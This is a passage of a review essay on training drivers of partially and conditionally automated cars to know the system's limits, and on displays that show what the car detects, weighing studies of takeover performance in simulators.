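> When fog starts to hide the road ahead, you may have to drive. Put down what you are doing. If this symbol appears and you hear this tone, look around you, take the wheel and drive. If the fog gets thicker and there is no signal, take over anyway, because the car may not have detected it. Heavy snow can cause the same problem. The car needs to detect the lane markings and cannot always do so.

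It begins with a scene that the driver can recognise, and its subject is "you" rather than "the system". It gives no figure for visibility because drivers would struggle to judge one by eye. The symbol and tone come next because explaining the request made the largest difference to drivers' first response.

The instruction to look around comes from *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Yao, 2021). Yao taught drivers a routine of calming down, checking the traffic and then taking over smoothly, instead of a set of limits. The training made them turn the wheel less sharply, and they generally maintained their performance for a week.

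The only other scene in the lesson is snow, chosen because it resembles fog. The fact about lane markings comes last, as a reason for the advice. The lesson does not mention how well the car drives in clear weather. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) compared training that stressed a system's capabilities with training that stressed its limitations. Drivers in the capabilities group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals.

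A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, so the lesson would start, "Watch the road at all times. When fog starts to hide it, take over without waiting for a signal." Telling that driver to "put down what you are doing" would wrongly imply that doing something else was acceptable until the fog arrived.

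## How drivers are trained, and how long the training lasts

A lesson like the one about fog helps only if drivers receive and remember it. It would usually appear in the owner's manual. *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023) cites a survey of 365 drivers in which 41 per cent had not read their manual and the others had read half of it on average.

Researchers have tried to improve on the manual with videos, computer exercises, simulators and virtual reality. Some test what drivers know after the training, while others test whether drivers switch the automation on only in suitable conditions, or how well they take over. Drivers may improve on one of these measures but not on the others.

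### Learning what the car treats as a hazard

Siobhan Merriman and her colleagues at the University of Southampton modelled an online course on the British hazard perception test, in which learner drivers watch video clips and click when they see a hazard developing. But a hazard for an automated car may not look like one to a person. For example, few drivers would worry about worn lane markings on an empty motorway in good weather.

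The course was about an imaginary Level 4 car that worked best on fairly straight motorways with clear lane markings, at 50 to 70 mph (80 to 113 km/h) and in dry, dull weather. The car was moderately reliable on dual carriageways, in light rain and in moderately bright sunshine. Drivers were not to use it in heavy rain, snow, fog or glare, on sharp bends, or where there were potholes, debris, roadworks or poor markings. A Level 4 car should not switch on in such conditions, but the researchers doubted that early models would always detect them, so they taught drivers to decide for themselves.

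Trainees first read about suitable and unsuitable conditions for using the automation, and about clues that a hazard is coming, such as road signs and the behaviour of other drivers. They then watched 20 clips of ordinary driving, each 20 to 50 seconds long. After each clip they rated how reliable the automation would be, decided whether it was safe to switch on, and explained why. They received written feedback with the right answer and the hazards they should have seen.

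Merriman and colleagues tested the course on 96 British drivers in 48 pairs. They matched the pairs on age, on gender where possible, and on how strongly each driver believed that events on the road depend on their own actions. Everyone read a nine-page manual, and one member of each pair also took the course. Before and after the training, all the drivers judged 20 clips without feedback.

Drivers who only read the manual improved from 11.1 correct answers to 13.9, while those who also took the course improved from 9.8 to 17.8.

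However, conditions were unsuitable in 17 of the 20 test clips, so a person who answered "no" every time would have scored 17. The course had the same proportion of unsuitable clips, and some trainees may have just learned to say no. Huang, Yan and He's two measures would have distinguished that habit from an ability to tell suitable conditions from unsuitable ones.

The drivers' explanations suggest that they learned from the training. When they first saw clips with poor lane markings, 46 of the 48 drivers in each group thought the automation was safe to use, for reasons such as "clear road" and "good visibility". After training, 39 of the drivers who took the course and 24 of those who only read the manual noticed the poor markings and gave them as the reason not to use it.

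Trust in automation fell by a similar amount in both groups, probably because both the manual and the course emphasised unsafe conditions. Participants took the second test five minutes after the training, and none of them drove.

### The same course in a driving simulator

Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, tested whether the course changes drivers' behaviour. They divided 45 drivers into three groups of 15: one had no training, one read the manual, and one took the online course. The course taught a routine called RUDPA: recognise the car's alert, understand it, decide whether to switch on the automation, prepare and act. The researchers still called the car Level 4, although drivers now had to do some monitoring in moderately reliable conditions.

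Each driver went through five motorway scenarios in a stationary Land Rover facing large screens. After 30 seconds the car announced that automation was available, and the driver had two minutes to switch it on or decline. The car made this offer every time, even when the road had potholes or debris, or a torch on the roof produced glare on the screen. The table shows how many of the 15 drivers in each group decided correctly.

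| Scenario | Correct decision | No training | Manual | Course and routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway in the countryside | Switch on | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Busier motorway in a built-up area | Switch on | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Potholes | Decline | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Debris | Decline | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Glare | Decline | 3 | 14 | 13 |
| Total out of 75 | | 43 | 55 | 57 |

Both trained groups made significantly more correct decisions than the untrained group, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The course's large advantage over the manual in the online test had nearly disappeared. With 15 drivers per group and five decisions per driver, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected, but one as large as the difference in the online test should have been detectable.

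Most of the benefit of training came from the glare scenario. The manual group made 12 more correct decisions than the untrained group, 11 of them about glare. The course group made 14 more, 10 of them about glare. Some untrained drivers thought the car's sensors would see better than they could. Others reasoned, "if I can see, so can the automation". Learning that glare impairs the car was enough to correct both mistakes, and drivers could learn this as well from the manual as from the course.

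Training helped much less with potholes. Ten of the 15 drivers who had taken the course switched the automation on, and none of the ten mentioned the road surface when asked why. They may not have noticed the potholes, or they may have thought them harmless to the car, which would be a gap in their mental model. Merriman and colleagues did not track eye movements, so they could not tell which.

In the debris scenario, by contrast, nearly all the drivers who wrongly switched on the automation had noticed the first obstacle. Most of them knew that it mattered, but once they had passed it, they assumed that the rest of the road was clear.

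According to the paper's abstract, drivers who took the course found their decisions easier and less demanding than drivers who read the manual did, felt less time pressure and needed less effort. The results only partly support this, because mental demand was the only one of the six workload ratings that differed significantly.

Merriman and colleagues also credit the course with giving drivers better mental models, based on the reasons drivers gave. In one scenario suitable for automation, two drivers from the course group declined to use it because of "thunder" and "unclear road markings", neither of which was present. The researchers counted this reasoning as correct because both conditions would have been unsafe, but the course may also have primed these drivers to see hazards that weren't there.

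Deciding when to switch the automation on can affect takeovers, since a driver who leaves it off in fog will not get a takeover request there. Merriman and colleagues also suggest that a driver who knows not to switch it on in heavy rain will know to switch it off when heavy rain starts. They did not test this, and deciding to switch off is harder. In the simulator, an alert prompted drivers to decide whether to switch on, and they had two minutes to do so. A driver whose car is already driving itself has to think of switching off without a prompt, possibly while reading.

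### Check, assess, take over

Other researchers have taught the takeover itself. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) developed a routine at the University of Nottingham called CHAT ("check, assess, takeover"). They accept that drivers need a good mental model of the car but doubt that it is enough, because recalling how a system works takes mental effort when the driver has to act quickly. Pilots face the same difficulty in emergencies and rely on memorised checklists. CHAT is meant to become as automatic as "mirror, signal, manoeuvre", which British learners are taught for ordinary driving.

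When the car requests a takeover, the driver follows these steps in order:

1. **Check.** Drivers check themselves first, since they may have moved the seat while the car was driving. They then look for hazards and check all the mirrors and the blind spots.
2. **Assess.** They work out their position on the road, what the road and the traffic are doing, and what they will have to do next, such as move across for an exit.
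3. **Take over.** Only then do they turn their attention to the steering wheel and pedals.

Trainees learned the routine from a 15-minute narrated slide presentation. The first half explained the levels of automation and warned that road type, weather and daylight could all limit a Level 3 car. It also advised drivers to keep track of the road and their route so that they could predict a takeover request. The second half introduced CHAT, and an exercise followed. Trainees viewed a road scene from above, imagined themselves in a blue car and decided what to check and assess. A commentary then pointed out the vehicles around the car, including one in its blind spot.

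Shaw and colleagues compared 11 drivers who had this training with 13 who spent the same time reading a manual based on Tesla's. All of them used a simulated Level 3 car on a dual carriageway and could do whatever they liked while it drove itself. Most used phones, tablets or laptops, and some brought books. They knew beforehand that they would have to take over and leave at the next exit. After about ten minutes, the car gave them a minute's notice. During that minute, another car drove up close behind them, as if its driver were impatient to overtake.

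| Measure | CHAT training | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during about ten minutes of automation | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks between the notice and the takeover | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Drivers who saw the car close behind | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |
| Time from the notice to the first look at the road | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time before the driver gave up the other activity | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |

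The mirror checks partly measure whether drivers followed instructions, because the training had told them to make those checks. The tailgating car is better evidence, because drivers who had learned CHAT knew about it and most of the others had missed it, which could have mattered if they had needed to brake.

Yet they did not drive measurably better afterwards. In the ten seconds after the takeover, the two groups were similar in how much they wandered in the lane, how often they corrected their steering and how close they came to other vehicles. Shaw and colleagues point out that the takeover was undemanding and that the training had not covered vehicle-handling skills. Drivers also had little chance to benefit from what they had noticed, because the tailgating car dropped back as soon as they took control.

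Drivers who had learned CHAT waited 4.3 seconds between their last mirror check and the start of the lane change, compared with 2.2 seconds for drivers who had read the manual. Shaw and colleagues interpret the longer wait as caution, but it could also make the mirror check less reliable. A car at 70 mph covers about 135 metres in 4.3 seconds, and the traffic behind may have changed by then.

The minute's notice was also much longer than the ten seconds UN Regulation 157 gives drivers. Drivers who had learned CHAT took more than seven seconds on average just to look at the road. They knew they had a minute and might have been faster with less time, but the experiment does not show whether anyone can check, assess and take over within ten seconds.

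### Practising on a computer and in virtual reality

In the United States, Roberts and Ebadi (2020) developed computer-based training to make Level 2 drivers more aware of the operational design domain and better at taking control when the car left it. *Training to Improve Drivers’ Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, their report for the university research centre SAFER-SIM, compares drivers who received this training with a group that read a manual and a group that received placebo training. The computer-trained drivers took back control more effectively at the system's limits and had better situation awareness than either of the other groups.

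Any training session may make people more alert or more eager to do well, and a placebo group helps control for this. The result therefore supports the idea that learning about the car's limits can improve drivers' takeovers. Boelhouwer and colleagues, however, had found no such benefit.

Roberts, Hanson and colleagues describe a similar comparison, in which 36 drivers received a manual, a placebo or a programme called 3M ("mistakes, mentoring and mastery"). Judging by the name, trainees first make mistakes, then receive help and practise until they get it right. Drivers with 3M training also took back control more effectively. The two publications share authors and may describe the same experiment, so they are best treated as one result.

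Virtual reality lets trainees practise the physical part of a takeover as well. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, compared three versions of a training tour that a car dealer or rental company might offer, each about an hour long. They divided 84 people, with an average age of 24, into four groups of 21. One group had no training, one watched a video, and two drove in virtual reality headsets, one using a game controller and the other a steering wheel and pedals.

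All three tours covered the car's functions and limits, its sensors, the driver's role and the takeover procedure. Trainees in virtual reality spent about ten minutes walking round the car to look at its camera, radar, ultrasonic sensor and satellite positioning sensor. They then practised for about half an hour, taking control from the car and handing it back. The video group watched the same kinds of situation without taking part.

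Everyone then took a knowledge test and drove a simulated Level 3 car while watching a nature series on a tablet. Three times, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane and the car requested a takeover, giving them ten seconds to respond.

| Training | Score on the knowledge test | Time to take over at the first blocked lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 4.63 s |
| Video | 46.1% | 3.72 s |
| Virtual reality with a game controller | 63.0% | 2.94 s |
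| Virtual reality with a wheel and pedals | 65.8% | 2.83 s |

Groups that knew more also took over faster, but their knowledge may not be the reason. The virtual reality groups had already practised several takeovers, which alone could explain their faster responses. The video group is more informative because its members had no practice and still responded nearly a second sooner than untrained drivers. But they had seen takeovers explained and had also learned about the sensors, so the comparison does not show how much each helped.

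By the second blocked lane, the groups no longer differed significantly in takeover time. Untrained drivers had apparently learned as much from one real request as the others had from an hour of training. The training can still help, because an owner's first urgent takeover may come months after buying the car and may be the only one. At the first blocked lane, the fastest group took over 1.8 seconds sooner than the untrained group, and a car at 100 km/h travels 50 metres in that time.

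The quality of the takeover improved less than its speed. The group that had practised with a wheel and pedals at first kept a steadier lane position than the other three groups, but this advantage also disappeared after the second blocked lane. The type of training had no significant overall effect on how close drivers came to a collision.

The most realistic version also had the worst side effects. Of the people who used a wheel and pedals in the headset, 43 per cent reported moderate or severe disorientation and 38 per cent dizziness. The figures for the game controller were 19 and 23 per cent.

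Older drivers might gain more from practice than this young group did. In an experiment by Sportillo and colleagues, which Merriman and colleagues cite, drivers aged 56 and over reacted slowest to takeover requests after video training. After training in augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a view of the real surroundings, they were about as fast as drivers under 36.

All of these experiments took place on screens or in simulators. Practice with an instructor in a real car could be more realistic, but it would cost more, and the instructor could not safely stage a blocked lane at high speed.

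### Whether the training lasts

Merriman and colleagues, Shaw and colleagues, and Ebnali and colleagues tested drivers soon after training but not later. The repeated takeovers in the virtual reality experiment took place in a single session, so they show the effect of practice but not how much drivers forget over time.

Experiments on what to teach drivers had the longest follow-ups. Yao's trainees generally maintained their performance for a week. DeGuzman and Donmez followed up after at least four weeks, which is still short compared with the years people keep a car, and they used only filmed situations.

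The online course, with its exercises, might work better than the manual in the long run, even though the two groups did about equally well in the simulator on the day. Merriman and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Minnick and colleagues which suggests that people remember more after a month if they took an active part in learning.

Drivers can forget their training, but they can also unlearn good habits through uneventful experience. Shaw and colleagues describe an earlier Nottingham experiment in which people commuted in a simulated Level 3 car for a week. They swerved badly in the first ten seconds after taking control, but their handling improved over the week. Meanwhile, they made less and less effort to find out what was happening around them before they took over, and continued with their own activities for longer.

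So experience improved the drivers' steering but weakened the habit of checking that CHAT is meant to teach. A single drive immediately after the lesson cannot show whether drivers would still use CHAT after a week of such commutes, or a year. A driver who checks the mirrors at 50 routine takeovers and finds nothing gets little reward for the effort.

Ebnali and colleagues recommend periodic refresher training, either in the car or at driving schools, because urgent takeovers are too rare for drivers to stay practised. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the car's display could prompt the driver to follow the routine at each takeover. The driver would then have less to remember, but would depend on the car to detect that a takeover was needed.

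### What ordinary buyers receive

Buyers of Level 2 cars have generally received no training beyond the manual, according to Shaw and colleagues and to Merriman and colleagues. Many dealers offer a demonstration, and owners told researchers they prefer to learn about a new car at the dealership. But Ebnali and colleagues cite a study in which the quality of this instruction varied greatly between salespeople, and some owners were misinformed.

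*Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems*, a pilot study from Virginia Tech, notes that drivers clearly prefer to learn by trial and error, although formal instruction gives them a better understanding. Trial and error is also dangerous, because a driver may learn that the car does not stop for stationary lorries only when it fails to stop for one. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025) therefore set out, in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, to develop training that drivers would use.

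Getting people to finish a course is an obstacle. In the first Southampton study, participants received £10 and had 48 hours to complete the training and the second test online. Even so, 12 of the 112 volunteers did not finish in time. Car owners with no payment or deadline would probably be less likely to finish, especially if the course took 45 minutes, as this one did on average.

Merriman and colleagues want training to be compulsory. They argue that the untrained group in their simulator experiment best represents real owners, because so few people read the manual properly. Among the participants who said they had read the manual for their own car, only a tenth had read all of it. But in the same experiment, people who read the manual made about as many correct decisions as those who took the course, so much of the benefit might come from having the car make sure that its owner has read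 a few essential pages. Merriman and colleagues also mention compulsory reading as an alternative.

The UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review of 59 studies of Level 2 driving, also recommends better driver training, along with clearer displays and driver monitoring. The recommendation places no duty on carmakers or buyers. The review also warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on existing Level 2 research when considering newer systems of the kind UN Regulation 171 covers.

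Shaw and colleagues propose adding CHAT to the training of new drivers and offering it separately to experienced ones. The Nottingham researchers interviewed ten experienced drivers and expert driving instructors. Some suggested a separate licence for each level of automation, and most thought that anyone who might have to drive should be fully trained in manual driving. The interviewees generally believed that existing driving skills would be enough for automated cars, but they did not accurately understand what such cars could do or what the driver's role would be. Instructors would therefore need training before they could teach CHAT.

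## Displays that show the driver what the car detects

A display in the car can fill gaps in a driver's mental model, because the driver does not have to remember what it shows. For example, a driver might forget that ACC may ignore a stationary lorry. If a screen marks every vehicle the system has detected, the driver can still see that the lorry has no mark.

A display could also correct a driver's mistaken belief about what the car detects. Drivers in Sullivan and Flannagan's study continued to believe that adaptive cruise control detects vehicles of all sizes. A display that left a motorcycle unmarked would show them otherwise in ordinary traffic, before the car ever failed to brake for one.

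### What a display can show

Designers can choose from four kinds of content: the objects the car has detected, the range and status of its sensors, an overall estimate of how reliable the automation is, and the path the car plans to take. The choice matters most in a silent failure, when no takeover request comes. For example, the software in a Level 2 car may not recognise a lorry that has stopped in the lane ahead.

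| Content of the display | What the driver sees in this failure | What the display leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | Boxes around other vehicles, none around the lorry | Whether the car will brake for the objects it has detected |
| Sensor range and status | A sensor in working order, with the lorry inside its range | Whether the software has recognised what the sensor registers |
| Overall reliability | A good rating | What the problem is when the rating falls |
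| Planned path | A line that runs straight into the lorry | Why the car has planned it |

The sensor status and the reliability rating depend on the system's checks of itself, so they look normal when those checks miss a failure. They are more useful for limits the system can identify, such as a bend that is too sharp. A driver can notice a failure the system has missed by comparing the displayed boxes and planned path with the road.

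### Six silent failures and four displays

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested boxes and planned paths with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42, who supervised a Level 2 car in a moving simulator. Everyone drove through the same city, but they saw different things projected onto the road ahead:

- One group saw no added information.
- One saw boxes around detected objects: blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for signs and traffic lights.
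- One saw a green line for the car's path over the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping distance.
- One saw both the boxes and the path.

Half of each group drove by day and half at night, which left six people in each combination.

Each driver encountered six silent failures on one loop of road. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three involved hazards that were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. During a failure, the display either showed no box around the hazard or showed the green line running through it. The car gave no other sign of the failure. After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust in the car and how safe they had felt.

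Drivers rated their awareness 5.2 out of 7 on average. Those who saw boxes rated it 0.61 points higher than those with no display. Those who saw both the boxes and the planned path rated it 0.45 points lower than those who saw only the boxes.

Showing the planned path did raise trust. On a range of 0 to 91, trust scores were 15.5 points higher with the path alone than with no display, and 20.8 points higher with both. This is a little worrying, because drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to respond to a hazard.

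Whether drivers took over depended far more on whether it was day or night and whether the hazard was visible than on the type of display, which had no significant direct effect. The odds of a takeover were about 15 times as high by day as at night, and nine times as high for visible hazards as for hidden ones. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues describe a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers were more aware at night, but their tables show awareness was 0.25 points lower at night.

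The measure of success was also generous. A takeover counted as successful if the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10 per cent during the event, and the simulator then skipped the rest of the event. A reaction that came too late to avoid a crash could therefore still count as a success. The paper counts 186 successes among 218 outcomes, although 48 drivers with six events each should give 288.

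### Did awareness make the difference?

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware. They used path analysis, which splits an effect into links and estimates each one. One link, a, is how much a display raised rated awareness. The other, b, is how much likelier a takeover became as rated awareness rose, with the type of display held constant. Whatever difference remains between displays at equal awareness is the direct effect. Then

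indirect effect = a × b

total effect = indirect effect + direct effect

For the boxes, a was 0.840 and b was 0.512, so the indirect effect (a × b) was 0.43. These values are in the statistical model's units, not percentage points.

| Display, compared with none | Indirect effect on takeover success | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
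| Both | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

All three indirect effects were statistically significant and none of the direct effects were. Wang and colleagues take this as consistent with "full mediation", meaning that the displays worked entirely through awareness. But safety depends on the total effect, and for the planned path the direct and indirect effects cancel out. The total effect for the boxes is more encouraging but very uncertain, because the plausible range for the direct effect alone runs from −0.68 to 0.70.

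A display that did not improve safety could also produce a positive indirect effect. This would happen if the display made all drivers feel better informed, and if drivers who took over felt better informed than those who did not. Both links would be positive, so their product, the indirect effect, would be positive even if the display prompted no extra takeovers. The direct effect would then be negative and cancel the indirect one, as it does for the planned path.

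This is a real possibility because drivers gave the ratings after each event, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. The experiment gives good evidence for the first link, because the researchers decided who saw which display, but much weaker evidence for the second, because they could not control who was aware. In their regression, the relationship between awareness and success also differed between displays, but their path analysis used a single value of b for all of them.

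Wang and colleagues looked for support in recordings of brain activity. Drivers who rated their awareness higher had weaker alpha waves over the parietal cortex, a pattern that usually accompanies visual attention, but the statistical model containing this result explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. Drivers with higher ratings did not tense their arm or leg muscles earlier.

The displays may still be useful. The researchers calculated that, with 12 drivers per display, they had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so a larger experiment might find that boxes lead to more takeovers.

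### Why a missing box is easy to miss

When a display draws boxes around the objects the car detects, a missing box can't alert a driver who is looking at a phone, as a warning sound can. The driver has to see the pedestrian, notice that there is no box and conclude that the car may not brake. The driver has then already found the hazard, and the display adds only that the car hasn't detected it.

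That information is still valuable because it might have changed the minds of the test-track drivers who saw an obstacle and assumed the car could handle it. A missing box is less useful when the hazard is hidden. While the pedestrian is behind the advertising board, the display shows no box even if the system is working perfectly, so the driver has to recognise the board itself as a reason for caution.

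A missing box is also informative only if the display normally marks everything the car detects. If designers leave out parked cars to keep the view clear, the driver cannot tell whether the system has missed a parked car or detected it without showing it.

A display of the car's planned path may be easier to use, because a mistake appears as a misplaced line instead of something missing. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kyung Hun Jung and colleagues in which projecting a Level 2 car's planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures, but Wang and colleagues' own results for the planned path are less promising. The driver still has to be looking ahead. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Tyron Louw and colleagues in which drivers who were busy with other tasks responded more slowly when lane keeping failed silently.

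### Showing the state of the sensors

A sensor display comes closest to teaching drivers what the car can sense, but it leaves them with the most to work out. Yan, Baumann and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Visualization of Sensor Information for Automated Vehicles*, analysed the choices of 15 people who watched videos of a car approaching an obstacle on a two-lane road. After each video, they saw one of three displays and pressed a key to stop the car, let it drive round the obstacle or take control themselves.

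The simplest display gave no sensor information. Another had a tick or a cross for each radar, front and rear. The most detailed display added a triangle showing the range of each radar, coloured green if the radar's information was certain and red if it was not.

People took 1.84 seconds to choose with no sensor information, 2.98 seconds with the ticks and crosses, and 4.36 seconds with the triangles, the most detailed display. At 100 km/h, the speed of the car in the videos, a car travels 70 metres in the extra 2.5 seconds people took with the triangles compared with no sensor information. The extra time may have helped them choose, as they took control more often with the triangles and let the car go round the obstacle less often. But Yan and colleagues counted the choices without scoring them as right or wrong. Taking control makes sense if the front radar might miss an oncoming car,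 but much less sense if both radars are working. Trust did not differ between the displays.

How a display presents information may matter as much as what it contains. *Naturalism* (Pijnenburg, 2017), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared three displays overlaid on a video of the road. Each showed that the automation was detecting the lane edges and the objects ahead. In one version, two stripes and a dot stayed still. In another, the stripes curved with the road and the dot moved with the distance to the object ahead. In the most realistic version, the stripes lay along the actual lane edges and a disc lay flat on the road.

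Eighteen students each watched three five-minute videos and pulled a lever behind the steering wheel when a mark disappeared. They took an average of 1.08 seconds to respond with the still marks, 0.79 seconds with the curving stripes and 0.85 seconds with the most realistic version. The three averages differed significantly overall, but no two differed significantly from each other. They also rated the most realistic version as less mentally demanding than the curving stripes.

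Pijnenburg suspects that the moving marks helped because they responded to bends and nearby objects, which preceded failures. The students could see on the display that a failure was becoming more likely. However, the students were responding to a mark that disappeared, and in a silent failure the marks might stay in place.

### Showing how close the system is to its limit

A driver may not need to know about the radar if the car can show that it will soon be unable to handle the situation. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested an indicator of this kind with 40 French drivers aged 39 to 65. In their simulated Level 2 car, steering assistance stopped at sharp bends, in thick fog and where lane markings were worn away, while ACC could fail to handle fog or a slow vehicle in a traffic jam.

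Half of the participants had an ordinary instrument panel that showed which systems were on. The other half also saw a coloured cloud, which was yellow and medium-sized as a limit approached and large and red just before it. An icon and a short text gave the reason and an instruction, such as slowing to 85 km/h for a bend. Following the instruction could prevent the takeover. Slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in a bend, for example, reduces sideways acceleration, which depends on the square of the speed, by 11 per cent. Tones and vibrations in the steering wheel marked when control passed to the driver.

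Everyone read a tutorial about the limits and then drove in three sessions over three weeks. The drivers with the indicator learned more about two of the limits. On a scale from 0 to 10 (fully correct), they scored 6.2 on whether the automation works in any bend, compared with 4.3 for the other group. On whether ACC can slow down for any vehicle ahead, they scored 3.8 compared with 2.0, so both groups' answers were mostly wrong.

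Better knowledge did not lead to better driving. The indicator group drove no better at bends and in traffic jams, where they had learned more than the group with the ordinary panel. They kept closer to the middle of the lane only in fog, averaging about 0.30 metres from the centre compared with 0.43 metres for the other group, although they had learned no more about fog than that group had.

Monsaingeon and colleagues attribute this to differences between the indicator's text and its cloud. The text was visible for 20 seconds before a bend but only three seconds before fog, so drivers had time to learn from it at bends. In fog they may have responded to the cloud, whose size and colour they could notice without looking straight at it. The tones and vibration could also have helped in fog, although similar signals brought no measurable benefit at bends.

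In work published in 2007, Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee had more success using a continuous display to show drivers the limits of adaptive cruise control (ACC). According to Monsaingeon and colleagues, the display gave drivers more accurate mental models of ACC's limits in slow traffic and a longer time to collision when they had to brake hard. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that it worked better than their own display because it made a continuous sound, while theirs stayed silent until the automation had reached its limit. A continuous sound could let drivers track an approaching limit while watching the road.

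### Showing the traffic as well

A drawback of a good capability display is that drivers may rely on it to watch the road for them. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, reports this finding from a study of 24 new and 24 experienced drivers in Toronto. The simulated Level 2 car could brake at no more than 0.3 g (about 2.9 m/s²), so it could not cope if the vehicle ahead braked hard at close range. Participants could do a word-search task on a tablet.

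A third of the drivers saw only whether the automation was on. Another third had takeover requests and a capability display, which projected up to four green bars onto the road. The number of bars showed how hard the vehicle ahead could brake before adaptive cruise control could no longer stop the car in time. The last third had all of this and a small diagram of the surrounding traffic that showed possible paths and conflicts.

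Each driver encountered eight situations that someone watching the traffic could foresee, four of which required the driver to act. In one, a lorry slowed in the right-hand lane of a motorway and the car behind it got closer, suggesting that the car would soon pull out. He and colleagues looked for drivers who acted before the conflict was unmistakable, or at least prepared to act, for instance by moving a foot towards the brake.

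Compared with the basic display, the odds that a driver would act or prepare early were 2.6 times as high with the traffic diagram and less than a third as high with the capability display and no diagram. None of the drivers who had the capability display without the diagram acted early in any of the eight situations, though some moved a hand or foot into position and then waited for the request. This group also spent the most time looking at the tablet after the first clues appeared.

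The requests still helped when the driver had to act. In those situations, drivers with the capability display kept a longer gap to the vehicle ahead than drivers with the basic display, and drivers who also had the traffic diagram kept the longest gap. When the car could handle the situation by itself, however, drivers with only the capability display came closer to the vehicle ahead than the other two groups did.

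Drivers found the automation more satisfying with the capability display than with the traffic diagram added. Those with the capability display also trusted the automation 1.6 points more on a seven-point scale than those with the basic display. Drivers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which display helps them anticipate trouble.

He and colleagues tested the diagram only in combination with the other information, so its effect alone is unknown. The diagram showed vehicle positions supplied by the simulator, not what the car had detected. It was never wrong, and it included only the vehicles that mattered to the coming conflict. A real car would need data from other vehicles and from the road to come close to this. If it drew the diagram from its own sensors, the diagram would omit any vehicle they missed.

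### Clutter, distraction and a picture that looks complete

Adding information had a drawback in nearly all of these experiments. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, drivers reported lower awareness with boxes and a path than with boxes alone. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, participants took more than twice as long to decide with the detailed radar display as with none. Monsaingeon and colleagues' indicator raised workload ratings from 16 to 22 out of 60. The Toronto displays did not raise workload significantly, perhaps because the traffic diagram showed only relevant information.

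A display can also draw the driver's eyes away from the road. Before bends and stretches with worn markings, drivers who had Monsaingeon and colleagues' indicator looked at the instrument panel more than drivers without it. The researchers considered this a good sign that drivers were monitoring the automation, but it could equally mean that they were reading the panel when they should have been watching the road. Projecting the information onto the windscreen keeps the driver's eyes pointing forward, but a projected box or line can still hold their attention or obscure something behind it.

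The risk of misplaced trust grows as the display becomes more detailed. In 2021, Mark Colley and colleagues studied how displays based on semantic segmentation affect trust, situation awareness and mental workload. In semantic segmentation, software assigns every part of a camera image to a class such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. Colouring the image by class shows the driver how the car interprets the whole scene. In 2022, they studied the same effects for displays of detected objects, predicted movements and planned manoeuvres.

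A segmented view has an advantage over boxes when the software fails silently, because it might show a missed pedestrian in the colour of the road, a mistake the driver could see. But a fully coloured scene has no obvious gaps, so a driver who glances at it may assume that the car has recognised everything. Wang and colleagues group Colley's work with studies of cars that issue takeover requests, and point out that much research on explanations assumes the car perceives its surroundings correctly. It is hard to tell from drivers' responses to an accurate display whether they would notice a mistake.

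A display may accurately show which objects the car has detected without showing how the car will respond to them. An adaptive cruise control system might mark a stationary lorry and still not brake for it. A driver who has learned to rely on the markings would then have more reason to wait before braking.

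## Whether knowing the limits lets drivers anticipate a takeover request

A lesson or a display can teach a driver the car's limits, but the driver still has to use that knowledge on the road. The third step of the claim is that informed drivers can anticipate a takeover request, and the fourth is that anticipating it makes the takeover safer. Few experiments test either step directly, because in most experiments the request sounds before anyone can tell whether the driver expected it.

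### From a cue to an action

Anticipation has several stages, and a driver can fail at any of them. Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself towards roadworks.

| Stage | At the roadworks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a cue | The driver sees a yellow sign | The driver is reading |
| Match it to a known limit | The driver remembers that the automation does not work in roadworks | The driver never learned this, or has forgotten it |
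| Expect the request | The driver concludes that the car will soon hand over control | The car has coped so often that the driver assumes it will cope again |
| Prepare or act | The driver puts down the phone and takes the wheel | The driver decides to wait for the signal |

Each stage depends on the one before, so the chances multiply:

P(early action) = P(notice) × P(match) × P(expect) × P(act)

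Each probability here is conditional on the driver having got through the previous stage. A driver with an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of the four stages acts early only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41 per cent of the time. Teaching the limits mainly improves the second stage, matching a cue to a limit. If the driver always succeeded at that stage, the figure would rise only to 0.8³ ≈ 51 per cent.

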